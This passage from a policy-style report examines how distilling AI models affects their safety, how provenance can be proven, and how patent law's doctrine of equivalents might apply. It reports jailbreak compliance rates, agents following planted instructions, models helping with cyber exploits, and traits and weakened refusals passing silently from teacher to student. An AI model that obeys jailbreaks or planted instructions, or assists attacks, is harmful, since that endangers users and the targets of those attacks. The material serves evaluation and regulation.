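| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
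| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Four students became worse at recognising risk and two became better. Four gave fewer harmful replies, while two gave some where their Instruct counterparts had given none. The share of risky questions each model refused changed by less than five percentage points.

These figures only partly compare the students before and after distillation, because Zhang and colleagues treat the Instruct versions as the starting points, while DeepSeek lists the plain pre-trained versions for five of the six students. Those five had no earlier safety training to lose, yet they refused about 60% of the risky questions. They must have learned to refuse from R1's text or from refusals already in their pre-training data.

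Results on other kinds of behaviour are mixed too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. Under one attack designed to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 49.7% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 96.5%. But the distilled models responded to 10.5% of harmless prompts with stereotypes, compared with 4.9% for the others.

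A maker can repair much of the damage with little extra training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety questions with worked reasoning. The refusal rate rose by 18.4 percentage points and risk recognition by 10.7, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. So weak safeguards in a student may only mean that its maker did not do this training.

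### Damage from fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless text can weaken its refusals even without a teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of distillation and of fine-tuning without a teacher. They took small safety-trained models from three families and distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using a public set of harmless instructions. They also fine-tuned each small model on the answers included in that set.

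Distillation raised the Llama model's compliance with harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 12.2% to 39.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to only 22.5%, so the teacher seems to have made the model less safe here. The other two model families show no such effect on the tests where their distilled models deteriorated most. Gemma's harmful compliance rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with distillation and to 53.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen's rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with distillation and to 31.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

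The format of the training examples also mattered. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out during distillation, Gemma's harmful compliance rose to 19.2%, compared with 51.4% with the markers included. The two students had the same teacher, base model and data, so a regulator who knew their full lineage could not have predicted the 32-point difference.

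A student can be less safe than both the model it copies and the base model it was built on. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports that an extracted copy of a medical model gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 66% for the original and 46% for the copy's untouched base model.

### The official evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

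The best-known safety results for Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, an update of R1 and DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

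CAISI has also tested the Kimi models from Moonshot, another Chinese company. The findings it published in late 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking cover ability, censorship and adoption, but not refusals. It tested the later Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released K3's weights, so other companies can run it without any filter Moonshot might add to its own service.

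American companies accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling their models. The evaluations cannot show whether any such distillation caused the loss of the teachers' safeguards, because they compare models from different makers, which also differ in their base models, their data and the amount of safety training they received. Such choices can have a large effect. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, yet in the company's own tests with jailbreaks and no filter, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%.

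The censorship results also suggest that the makers' own choices shaped their models' behaviour. In a CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. That pattern is unlikely to come from an American teacher model. Chinese models also don't all look equally weak, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's safeguards and security as "mixed".

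Isolating the effect of distillation on safety would require a second training run without the American text, as it would for ability. The cause of Kimi K3's weak safeguards makes little difference to a company deciding whether to use the model, but it matters a great deal for a rule that would restrict models because they were distilled.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If a student learned only what its examples visibly show, a maker could remove an unwanted trait by removing every example of it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can fail. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models in four steps:

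1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, and then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The student was a fresh copy of the same model and never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

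In one version, the original model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the student named it 50.4% of the time at the best setting.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start from identical weights, and that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ_T. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J Δθ_T, where J is the matrix showing how the outputs respond to small changes in each weight. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

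$$\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta_T\cdot\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The second expression measures whether the two changes point in the same direction. It is a squared length, so it is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore pulls the student's weights partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, if the trait affects the numbers at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step, near the shared starting point, and that later steps may drift away.

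The argument does not hold if the student starts from different weights. Most of the difference between the two models' outputs is then unrelated to the teacher's trait, and the same change to the weights can have a different effect in each model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find some in small models of about 160 million weights, but it was far weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. In the same-model case, 97% of students were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

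The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, but not when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the test conversation differed from those used in training. With no instructions, the wolf's share dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues did get a trait to transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so calling the effect an "artifact" is probably too strong. But transfer depends so much on the settings that it is hard to predict from the teacher alone.

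A student can inherit a teacher's weakened refusals in a similar way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusals of two teachers and collected their answers to harmless questions. For each, they trained one student on these answers and a control student on the normal teacher's answers to the same questions. The weakened Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful prompts, its student to 60% and the control to 6%. For Llama-2, the figures were 97%, 33% and 2%. But a Llama-2 teacher that was unsafe 45% of the time produced a student that was unsafe only 5% of the time. König and colleagues removed repetitive and failed answers but did not screen for tone, so the students may have learned partly from visible signs such as fewer warnings.

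A trait can also persist through more than one round of copying. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains in which each student becomes the next one's teacher. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the chain.

The risk is greatest when teacher and student share a base model, as when a company distils one version of its own model into another. It is much smaller when an outsider distils a closed model, because they don't have the teacher's starting weights. R1 and its students also have different base models, so any habits they share probably passed through the visible text.

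### Abilities the teacher only suppressed

Distillation can also fail to pass on a dangerous ability. Developers sometimes try to remove such an ability with further training, known as unlearning, but this usually only hides it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student of such a model would have the hidden ability too. The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous ability. They then suppressed the model's Korean and distilled it into a student that started from random weights. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the suppressed model recovered the language quickly and the student much more slowly. In some cases the student was almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. They found similar results when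 they suppressed multiplication and division instead.

Lee and colleagues trained the original model, which knew English and Korean, to imitate a model that knew only English, until their outputs were almost identical. They did the same with a student that started from random weights. The two imitators behaved alike, but the one that started from the original model's weights relearned Korean far faster. A similarity test based on behaviour would have treated them as the same model, even though one needed only a short fine-tuning run to regain the unwanted ability.

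This protection takes a lot of computation because the student has to learn everything else from scratch. One variant partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. In the small experiments, this took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for full retraining. On a more realistic test of knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons, the variant slowed relearning but lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off.

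Most students made by outsiders would get little of this benefit. DeepSeek's students started from pre-trained models, and anything dangerous those models had learned could remain in the students. The heavy student among the five example models could have learned what T's owner had suppressed even if it started from random weights, because its maker spent 60% of the training operations on data other than T's unpublished outputs.

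### Whether the teacher's evaluation can stand in for the student's

A safety evaluation of T as its owner sells it covers T's weights, filters and account checks. Neither the heavy student nor the light student has any of these. Even a test of T's weights alone would be a poor substitute for testing the students. Zhou and colleagues found the R1 student less safe than both its teacher and its base model on two of six tests, and the extracted medical model was also less safe than both of its sources. So a regulator could not use the worse of the two sources' results as a lower bound on a student's safety.

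The fine-tune also needs its own evaluation, because training on harmless examples weakened refusals in all three model families that Budathoki and colleagues tested. T's results are most reliable for the quantised copy, since nobody has trained it further. But quantisation still changes some answers, and if T was tested with its filters on, the results are weak evidence of how a copy behaves without them.

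A bad safety result for the teacher is more informative about the student than a good one. If a teacher has weak refusals and shares a base model with its student, the student may also have weak refusals, even if its training data looks harmless. A good result for the teacher doesn't show that the student is safe, because the student's maker may have left refusals out of the training data or used examples in a format that damages safety behaviour.

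Testing a student directly costs little compared with training it. Zhou and colleagues used about 8,100 test prompts and scenarios in total. For an open-weight student, the evaluator should also fine-tune a copy and see which abilities return, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

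## Proving that one model was trained on another

A regulator applying a lineage test has to find out what a model was made from, and the maker may not say. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing open-weight models, have no documented parent. Without the maker's help, an examiner has to work from the model itself or from the records of the company that owns the suspected source model.

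| Evidence | Needed from the source model | Needed from the suspect model | Can it reveal distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Weights | Weights | No |
| Comparison of answers | Answers, sometimes probabilities | Answers | Sometimes |
| Watermark | Secret key and marked text | Answers; weights allow a stronger test | Yes |
| Query logs | The provider's records | Nothing | They show access, not training |

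### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal arrangement in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test statistically whether two models were trained independently. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and the random numbers at the start of training largely determine which unit ends up with which role. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position, whereas the pairing looks random if the two started from separate random numbers. The test then calculates a p-value, the probability that two independent models would line up at least this well by chance.

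Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The test flagged all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, starting from its parent's weights. The test did not flag two models trained on the same data by the same method but from different random starting values. Its false positive rate, the share of independent pairs it wrongly flags, is mathematically guaranteed if both models have the same architecture and their training meets some common conditions. A second version handles different architectures and can identify individual copied layers. It has no such guarantee, although its results on the 141 independent pairs were consistent with one.

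Bin Adil and Aamir offer a quicker check that reads a few hundred megabytes of a model's file and compares them with a database of well-known base models. It identified the right parent for all 13 descendants they scored, and none of 107 unrelated pairs crossed the threshold for reporting a match. With only 107 pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. The tool also found no match for a model whose maker had added layers to its parent.

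None of these methods can detect distillation, because the student has its own weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher. A comparison of weights would correctly trace DeepSeek's R1 students to Qwen and Llama but find no sign of R1.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The paper lists six names, but according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, the accuser was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

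Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", which means that it has many parallel blocks and uses only some of them for each token. Developers can make such a model by duplicating parts of an ordinary one and continuing to train it, a technique called upcycling. Yoon and colleagues alleged that Huawei had done this. Their method has three steps:

1. In every layer, measure how widely the weights are spread (their standard deviation) in each of the four matrices of the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a passage to one another.
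2. Plot each matrix's spread from the first layer to the last, and rescale the curves so that only their shape matters.
3. Calculate how closely the two models' curves correlate, where 1 is a perfect match.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Among twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that the curves stay recognisable after known fine-tuning and in one known case of upcycling, in which the Qwen team had turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts.

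Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying it had not made Pangu by continuing to train another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged having referred to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. Using that code could explain similarities in the software, but not copied weights.

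The accusers' analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy in a web archive. Bin Adil and Aamir, who had no part in the dispute, write that it played out in the press "with no neutral party able to rerun the numbers". They use the same curves as one of their tool's four signals, so they evidently see value in the method, but they report no verdict on Pangu.

The correlation justifies investigation but is far from proof. Yoon and colleagues gave no false positive rate, and twelve models are too few to estimate a small one. A model has only a few dozen layers, and neighbouring layers often have similar values, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is only just above the highest of them. Similar training recipes might explain some of the similarity. The paper shows that descendants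 have similar curves, but a regulator also needs to know how often unrelated models do. Since both models' weights were public, the second test from Zhu and colleagues would have been more direct, because it checks for matching units and can compare models with different architectures.

### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works when the suspect model is available only through an API, as is often the case. The examiner gives the suspect and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. The examiner then repeats this with control models known not to be parents. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

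On two collections totalling more than 600 small models, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. These figures depend on the collections. In the larger one, 383 of 531 models were descendants, and a larger share of positive results would be wrong in a group with fewer descendants. The choice of controls also matters. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of positive results in the more varied collection were correct. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two medical models built independently may agree only because they share a subject. With more questions, the test found more true descendants but also picked up more resemblances between unrelated models.

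Identifying a distilled student's teacher is harder than identifying a fine-tune's parent, because fine-tunes tend to stay close to their parents. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) distilled five teachers into GPT-2, a small older model, and tried to identify each student's teacher from its text. Direct similarity between the texts was almost useless, but grammar worked better. A program that looked for common four-word patterns, such as a particular order of nouns and verbs, chose the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. But the program always chooses one of the five, so it would name a teacher even for a model trained on none of them.

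Newer methods do better. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports identifying the correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven real models tested, including DeepSeek's R1 students. A conference poster, *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), describes a method that pools weak signals from many questions and perfectly separated 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones. It notes that the raw score cannot guarantee a false positive rate. *Stemma* (2026) uses the source model's probabilities but only text from the suspect, so it would suit the owner of a closed model. It assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to avoid detection.

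### The 74.2% match between DeepSeek and ChatGPT

In early 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced a 74.2% "stylistic overlap" between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's models. According to Fudzilla, Copyleaks had trained three classifiers on text from models including Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's, and counted a match only when all three agreed. Tech.co wrote in *Study: DeepSeek Could Be Training on OpenAI's Output* that the result backed claims of foul play.

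The 74.2% figure is the share of R1's texts that the classifiers attributed to OpenAI. It is not the share of R1's training data that came from OpenAI, or the probability that DeepSeek distilled an OpenAI model. The classifiers' task was to recognise which model wrote a text, which software can do very well. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University could tell with 97% accuracy which of five models had written a text. But when R1 writes a text, the correct answer is R1, and a classifier that wasn't trained on R1's texts can only attribute the text to one of the models it was trained to recognise, or to none. Requiring all three classifiers to agree reduces random errors, but not errors that all three make for the same reason.

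One such reason is that people have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, so a company that trains on recent web pages will include OpenAI's text without ever querying OpenAI. DeepSeek has said that some pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions another source, crowd workers who use ChatGPT to do tasks they were hired to do themselves. A match in style is therefore likely whether or not DeepSeek distilled a model through the API, so it is weak evidence that it did.

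Copyleaks' test can also make the opposite error. *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) reports that the Copyleaks study found Microsoft's Phi-4, one of its comparison models, to be 99.3% independent. Yet Microsoft's technical report describes GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher model, so a model can evidently be trained on OpenAI's text without producing text that resembles it.

Similar outputs can mislead about whether one model was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities and found that Llama 2 was closer to the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, than to CodeLlama, which Meta had made from Llama 2. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a method for recognising models from their answers, warns that claims of copied weights or shared ancestry "require evidence beyond response similarity".

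### Watermarks that survive into a student

A provider can make its text easier to trace by adding a watermark. In one common scheme, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a "green list" of, for example, a quarter of the vocabulary, then makes those tokens slightly more likely to come next. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In 10,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 2,500 would be green. A count of 2,700 or more would occur by chance only a few times in a million.

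Sander and colleagues found that students pick up a faint version of this preference. They fine-tuned one Llama model on 100,000 questions and answers from another, varying the share that carried a watermark. With the student's weights, they could detect the watermark at a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried it. With only the student's answers, they needed about 10%. The examiner's prompts also contain watermarked text, which the student may repeat in its answers, so the count must exclude these repetitions. When the researchers included them, the answers-only test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, apparently near-certain proof, for a student that had never trained on watermarked text.

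At Meta, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test for suspects available only through an API. It converts the suspect's answers into the changes they would cause in the weights of a separate small model, and does the same for the teacher's text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the suspect never trained on the watermarked text, the real key should do no better than a decoy on average. The p-value comes from the real key's rank among the M decoys, where S is the similarity score for each key:

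$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of decoys with } S(\text{decoy})\ge S(\text{real key})}{M+1}$$

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Using decoys controls the false positive rate without requiring hundreds of independent models for comparison. Among 1,200 student models of 24 designs, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older test detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. Quantising the student to 8 bits made almost no difference.

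The test performed no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark. For student models distilled on mathematics, it also detected almost nothing when the examiner asked about programming or general conversation. A negative result on one subject therefore does not rule out distillation on another.

A watermark cannot reveal distillation from text generated before the provider began watermarking. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, so the method cannot detect distillation from earlier Claude models. A positive result also does not show how the maker of the suspected model obtained the text. Watermarked answers that customers post online would leave the same trace as answers the maker bought or obtained through false accounts.

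### Query logs

The provider's own records can fill part of that gap. They show what each account asked, when and how often, and what answers it received. Anthropic's counts of exchanges with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are evidence of this kind. But the records don't cover what happens after an answer leaves the provider, so they cannot show whether the customer trained a model on the text, tested a product with it or threw it away. If the accounts used false names, the provider also has to show who was behind them, and outsiders can check that only if they see the records. No general error rate exists for such attributions.

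Logs are more useful when combined with a test of the model. When Sander and colleagues knew exactly which answers the student's maker had received, they could detect the watermark from the student's answers alone, even when only 1% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. If they also had the student's weights, they could find strong evidence of training even without a watermark, by checking whether the student assigned unusually high probability to those answers.

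### How many false accusations to expect

Suppose a regulator uses a test with a 1% false positive rate to check 1,000 independently trained models against one teacher. On average, the regulator will wrongly conclude that 10 of them were trained on the teacher. Testing each model against ten possible teachers would produce about 100 false matches.

The number of correct accusations depends on how many real students there are. Suppose the regulator also tests 10 real students without knowing which they are, and the test detects the same share as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

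| Watermark depends on | False positive rate | Models wrongly accused | Students caught | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 preceding token | 1% | 10 | 8.6 | 54% |
| 3 preceding tokens | 1% | 10 | 6.5 | 61% |
| 1 preceding token | 0.1% | 1 | 7.9 | 11% |
| 3 preceding tokens | 0.1% | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |

If a test is "99% accurate" on independent models, it wrongly flags 1% of them, and most of the accused makers would be innocent. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories, so searching the whole site could produce tens of thousands of false matches. A match is much more likely to be correct when the regulator tests a single model it already has good reason to suspect, such as one whose maker appears in the teacher's query logs.

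A second test helps if its errors have different causes. Two independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would both wrongly flag the same model only once in 10,000 cases. Two tests of style would not achieve that rate, because text on the web written by ChatGPT could mislead both. For any consequential use, *DistDNA* recommends documents or evidence from the weights, and a way for the accused to contest the finding.

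### What an examiner could prove about the five models

An examiner with both sets of weights could probably link the quantised copy and the fine-tune to T. If their makers offered them only through an API, the examiner would have to rely on the models' answers, which would lead to more errors.

Comparing weights would not show that either student was trained on T. If T's owner watermarked T's answers, the examiner would have a good chance of detecting the heavy student. The result for the light student is harder to predict. T's answers account for 5% of its training operations, but its maker could have used them all in a short final stage, where they might make up most of the text. The independent model's maker never queried T, but the model could still test positive if its web data included enough of T's published answers.

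None of these tests can reliably tell whether T's text made up 5% or 40% of the training data. With a very small p-value, the examiner can be confident that T's text was in the data, but the p-value doesn't show how much there was. A watermark also cannot distinguish unpublished answers from those that T's customers had posted online. If a law sets a minimum share of unpublished outputs, the regulator will need the maker's training records to apply it.

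## Patent law's test for equivalents, applied to a distilled model

Neither student contains any of T's weights. For a rule to cover a student anyway, someone has to decide when a model with entirely different weights still counts as the same model. Patent courts have faced a similar question about machines and chemicals for more than 150 years. They answer it with the doctrine of equivalents, under which a product can infringe a patent even though it falls outside the patent's literal words.

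A legislature or an agency could use this doctrine as a pattern for a rule on when an export control, a licence or a safety law applies to a model. The doctrine does not currently govern that question.

### Graver Tank and the substituted metal

A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from making, using or selling. Each claim consists of elements, and a product infringes the claim literally only if it has all of them, as Patently-O's *Smartrend and the Stretching of Markman* (2025) explains. A copyist could therefore avoid literal infringement by copying an invention but replacing one element with something that works just as well.

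The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co.* (1950). Linde had patented a flux, a material used in electric welding. The claims covered a mixture of calcium fluoride and the silicate of an alkaline earth metal, a group that includes calcium and magnesium. Linde's own flux contained silicates of calcium and magnesium, while the competing flux contained silicates of calcium and manganese. Manganese is not an alkaline earth metal, so the competing flux did not fit the claims, but it worked identically and produced the same kind and quality of weld.

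The Court found infringement. Justice Jackson wrote that if patents covered only literal copies, their protection would be "a hollow and useless thing". He relied on a test under which a product infringes if it performs substantially the same function as the invention, in substantially the same way, with the same result. Chemists had testified that manganese and magnesium react similarly, and earlier patents had described manganese silicate in welding fluxes, so specialists knew that one could replace the other. Nobody had offered evidence that the competing flux came from independent research, and Jackson thought the trial judge could infer imitation.

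Justices Black and Douglas dissented. Black pointed out that the inventors had themselves tested manganese silicate, which made up 88.49% of the competing flux, and that the Court had already invalidated their broader claims, which included it. He argued that businesses should be able to rely on a claim's wording without having to predict how far a court with little technical knowledge would stretch it. Douglas added that the earlier patents on manganese silicate had expired, so the decision gave Linde a monopoly on something nobody could still patent.

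Jackson also remarked that two things equivalent to a third may not be equivalent to each other. When makers copy models in a chain, T may be close to its student, and that student close to its own student, but the last model may not be close to T. A rule based on equivalence would have to compare every model with T directly.

### The limits set by Warner-Jenkinson and Festo

In *Warner-Jenkinson Company v. Hilton-Davis Chemical Co* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously kept the doctrine of equivalents but narrowed it. Hilton Davis had patented a way to purify dye by filtering it through a membrane at a pH of about 6.0 to 9.0. Warner-Jenkinson used a similar process at a pH of 5.0, and learned of the patent only after it had begun using the process commercially. A jury found that Warner-Jenkinson had infringed unintentionally, and awarded Hilton Davis 20% of the damages it wanted.

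Justice Thomas wrote that courts must look for an equivalent to each element of a claim, not only compare the two inventions as wholes. They also may not read an element so broadly that it no longer limits the claim. He held that intent is irrelevant, so a company that developed its product independently can still infringe. He also held that courts should judge equivalence at the time of the infringement, so a substitute can count even if it was unknown when the patent was granted.

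In *Warner-Jenkinson*, the US Supreme Court acknowledged that the test of function, way and result suits mechanical devices but is often a poor fit for other products. The alternative is to ask whether the differences are "insubstantial", but this gives little guidance on which differences count as substantial. US courts still use both tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Doctrine of Equivalents Is Strong Patentee Tool, but Needs Care* (2026). Chinese courts also compare inventions feature by feature, looking for substantially the same means, function and effect, according to Managing IP's *Analysing Supreme Court cases on the doctrine of equivalents*.

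The public record of the patent application also limits which equivalents the owner can claim. Hilton Davis had added the pH range while its application was under review. The upper limit of 9.0 avoided an earlier patent, but no one had explained the lower limit of 6.0. The Court sent the case back and told lower courts to presume that any such unexplained change was necessary to obtain the patent. Unless the owner shows otherwise, it cannot claim equivalents for that element.

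The Court developed this limit in *Festo v. Shoketsu* (2002). Festo owned two patents on a magnetic cylinder that moves objects along a conveyor. During review, it had narrowed both patents to cylinders with a pair of one-way sealing rings, and had also limited one patent to cylinders with a magnetisable sleeve. A competitor then sold a cylinder with a single two-way ring and a sleeve that could not be magnetised.

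The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, had ruled that narrowing an element gives up every equivalent to it. In *Festo*, the Supreme Court rejected this rule as too rigid. Courts now presume that the owner gave up everything between the broad wording and the narrow wording. The owner can rebut the presumption by showing that the substitute was unforeseeable when the claim was narrowed, that the reason for narrowing it had little to do with the substitute, or that for some other reason no one could have expected the owner to describe the substitute. Justice Kennedy reasoned that the doctrine of equivalents exists because language cannot fully capture an invention, but that an applicant who had already written the broader claim was evidently able to describe what it covered.

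### The reverse doctrine

A claim's wording can also cover too much. *Graver Tank* describes a reverse doctrine of equivalents, under which a product that fits the literal words does not infringe if it does the same or a similar job in a substantially different way. The Federal Circuit's *Steuben Foods, Inc. v. Shibuya Hoppmann Corporation* (2025) shows that the doctrine now gives little protection.

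Steuben patented a machine that fills bottles through a valve. The valve moves between two sterile regions so that it does not carry germs into the food. In Shibuya's machine, the food passage matched the patent's term "second sterile region". Shibuya's expert testified that Steuben's machine sterilises the valve stem in that region, whereas Shibuya's keeps contaminants out with a flexible barrier. Steuben's expert described the principle more broadly, as a valve that never enters a non-sterile space. The jury decided for Steuben, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. The Federal Circuit reinstated it because the jury was entitled to believe Steuben's expert.

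The Federal Circuit noted that it had never upheld a finding of non-infringement based on the reverse doctrine. It called Steuben's arguments that Congress abolished the doctrine in 1952 "compelling" but did not decide the question.

In *Steuben*, the court also applied the ordinary doctrine of equivalents to a different patent, which covered a machine that adds a sterilising agent "intermittently". Both companies had agreed that the word meant non-continuously, and Shibuya's machine added the agent continuously. The court held that an element cannot be equivalent to its opposite, so continuous addition was not equivalent even if the bottles ended up equally sterile.

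### The UK test in Actavis

British courts came to a similar doctrine much later, in the UK Supreme Court's *Actavis UK Limited and others v Eli Lilly and Company* (2017). Lilly's patent covered the use of a cancer drug, pemetrexed disodium, together with vitamin B12, which prevents most of the drug's serious side effects. Actavis planned to sell other forms of pemetrexed for use with the vitamin, including a dipotassium salt. On an ordinary reading, "pemetrexed disodium" does not include them. The court nevertheless found infringement, and gave three questions as a guide:

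1. Does the variant achieve substantially the same result as the patent's inventive concept, in substantially the same way?
2. Would a specialist who knew that the variant achieved this result find it obvious that it did so in substantially the same way?
3. Would that specialist conclude that the patent's owner still wanted strict compliance with the words of the claim?

The patent owner wins if the answers are yes, yes and no. Lilly had lost under an older version of question 2 because a chemist could not have predicted, without testing, that another salt would work. The UK Supreme Court thought that version too demanding. It also saw no reason why a variant should avoid infringement merely because it was inventive enough to be patentable itself. By the same logic, a student model could contain much original work and still be equivalent to its teacher.

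The UK test compares the variant with the central idea of the invention, while the US test compares it element by element. British courts also use the record of the application only in limited circumstances. These choices leave more room for judgement, and judges in different countries can disagree. In an earlier dispute over a hair remover, the patent specified a helical metal spring and a competitor used a slotted rubber rod. An English judge found no infringement, but courts in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands found infringement. If several countries adopted the same equivalence rule for AI models, their courts could also disagree about the same student model.

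### Whether patents cover distillation itself

Patent law might also apply to distillation directly. According to Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, companies including Google hold patents related to distillation, but Anthropic does not. Jenkins thinks the owner of a patent on a model's architecture would probably have to prove that the new model's internal design falls within the patent's claims or is equivalent to them, and that showing similar behaviour would not be enough.

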